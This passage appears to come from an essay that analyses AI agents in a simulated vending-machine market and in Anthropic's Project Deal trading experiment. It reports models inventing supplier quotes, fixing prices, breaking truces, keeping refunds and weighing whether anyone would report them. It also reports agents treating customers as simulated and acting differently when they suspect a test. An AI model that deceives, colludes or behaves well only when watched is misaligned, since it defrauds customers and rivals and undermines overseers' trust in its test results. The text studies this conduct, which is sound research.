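Suppose each machine sells 100 bottles at $2.15 and makes a profit of $65. Andon Labs notes that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so at $2.14 Sol might sell all 300 bottles. It would then make $192, its rivals would make nothing and customers would save $3 in total.

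If competition would otherwise have brought the price down to $1.60, the agreement would have taken $165 from the buyers of those 300 bottles. When Sol broke the agreement, it mostly took from the other sellers money that the three of them were about to take from customers. The number of broken agreements is therefore a poor measure of harm to customers, who would gain if cheating led to a price war.

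TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol (the GPT model) and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later made similar proposals. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

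TechFeed notes that a few days earlier Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be true, since a model may seldom deceive people in ordinary use but often do so when it is instructed to do whatever it takes to make money.

### Which tactics created value

In the accounting introduced at the start, a bank balance measures *a*, the agent's own gain, but not *b*, the change for everyone else. The table sorts the main tactics by how they would affect real customers, suppliers and rivals.

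| Tactic | Effect on others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the machine stocked | Customers get things they value above the price | Value created and shared |
| Selling spare stock to a rival at a high markup | The rival can refuse, or buy and resell | Value created, mostly captured by the seller |
| Raising prices when a rival runs out | Customers pay more but can refuse | Value captured through exchange |
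| Inventing a lower quote | The supplier gets less than in an honest bargain but may still profit | Value captured by deceit |
| Promising a refund and keeping the money | The customer has paid for something worthless | Extraction |
| Sending rivals to expensive suppliers | Rivals pay more for their stock | Extraction |
| Fixing prices | Customers pay more than competing sellers would have charged, and some buy nothing | Extraction, with some value destroyed |
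| Secretly undercutting an agreed price | Rivals lose sales and customers pay slightly less | Value captured from rivals by deceit |

The invented quote is like the lie about the car's age, which wronged the buyer but still left him better off than if he hadn't bought the car. The cartel is like the monopolist who had other firms shut down, because without the agreement customers could have paid less at another machine.

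Fable 5's plan to supply a competitor could belong in more than one row. Selling him cheap stock would help him at first. But if he came to depend on it, he could no longer refuse later terms. Fable 5 could then make him raise his prices, and his customers would pay more.

### Instructions, penalties and simulated customers

An instruction to do "whatever it takes" could encourage a model to ignore limits it would otherwise observe. Running the same models with an added instruction to obey the law would show how much the wording matters. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 refused to fix prices in the same Arena runs in which Fable 5 kept proposing price-fixing.

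Weak enforcement also mattered, at least for Opus 4.8. The Arena lets agents report one another for unfair behaviour. Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it, decided that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 percent. In another case it declined because colluding was risky and "probably against the rules". Thompson's paperclip maker decides whether to steal in much the same way.

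Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. The two models behave alike while enforcement works, but only Sonnet 4.5's reason still applies when nobody is watching. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal what causes its choices, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. That would worry anyone who relied on punishment to deter small thefts, but Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one test.

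Many of the models also recognised that the business wasn't real. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 did. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer what it owed because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Bankrupting friends at a board game doesn't make someone a thief, and a model that knows its customers are imaginary may likewise treat real ones better.

But an agent could also treat real people worse than simulated ones. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to pass, and one that has learned to treat customers as imaginary may make the same mistake in a real shop. In the Sugarscape test, calling the world a game made GPT-4o less aggressive, whereas the Claude models used the simulation to justify taking more. Because the effect can go either way, researchers can't simply adjust the results downwards to estimate what the agents would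 do in real business.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. A Claude agent then bargained for each of them with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to approve them. The employees later met and exchanged the goods.

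The experiment shows how agents divide the gains when trade is the only option. It doesn't test whether they would choose trade over theft, because no agent could seize anything. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and later honoured the deals from only one. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in that version and one other. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

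For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical price. In the real market, people made an average of 5.4 deals each. Someone who sold in half of those deals and bought in the other half would lose about $14 by having Haiku instead of Opus.

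The same buyer paid $38 for one seller's broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80.

| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells for $38 | $8 | $42 | $50 |
| Opus sells for $65 | $35 | $15 | $50 |

Opus moved $27 from the buyer to the seller by ordinary bargaining. The total gain is the same at either price. Both people do better than they would without a deal, so neither suffered extraction by the no-interaction test, although a person with a weaker agent got a smaller share of the gain.

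Opus's clients also made about two more deals each than Haiku's. Opus may have created value by finding trades that Haiku missed, but some of the extra deals may have come from beating Haiku's clients to the same goods, with little or no increase in the total. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced only 186 deals, compared with an average of about 196 across all four markets (782 in total).

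Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. This is some evidence that a stronger bargainer can capture more without being told to, but the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the market was not designed to be especially competitive.

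The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Someone who can't tell that a better agent would have got $65 for the bicycle has little reason to look for one, so competition between agents may not correct the difference.
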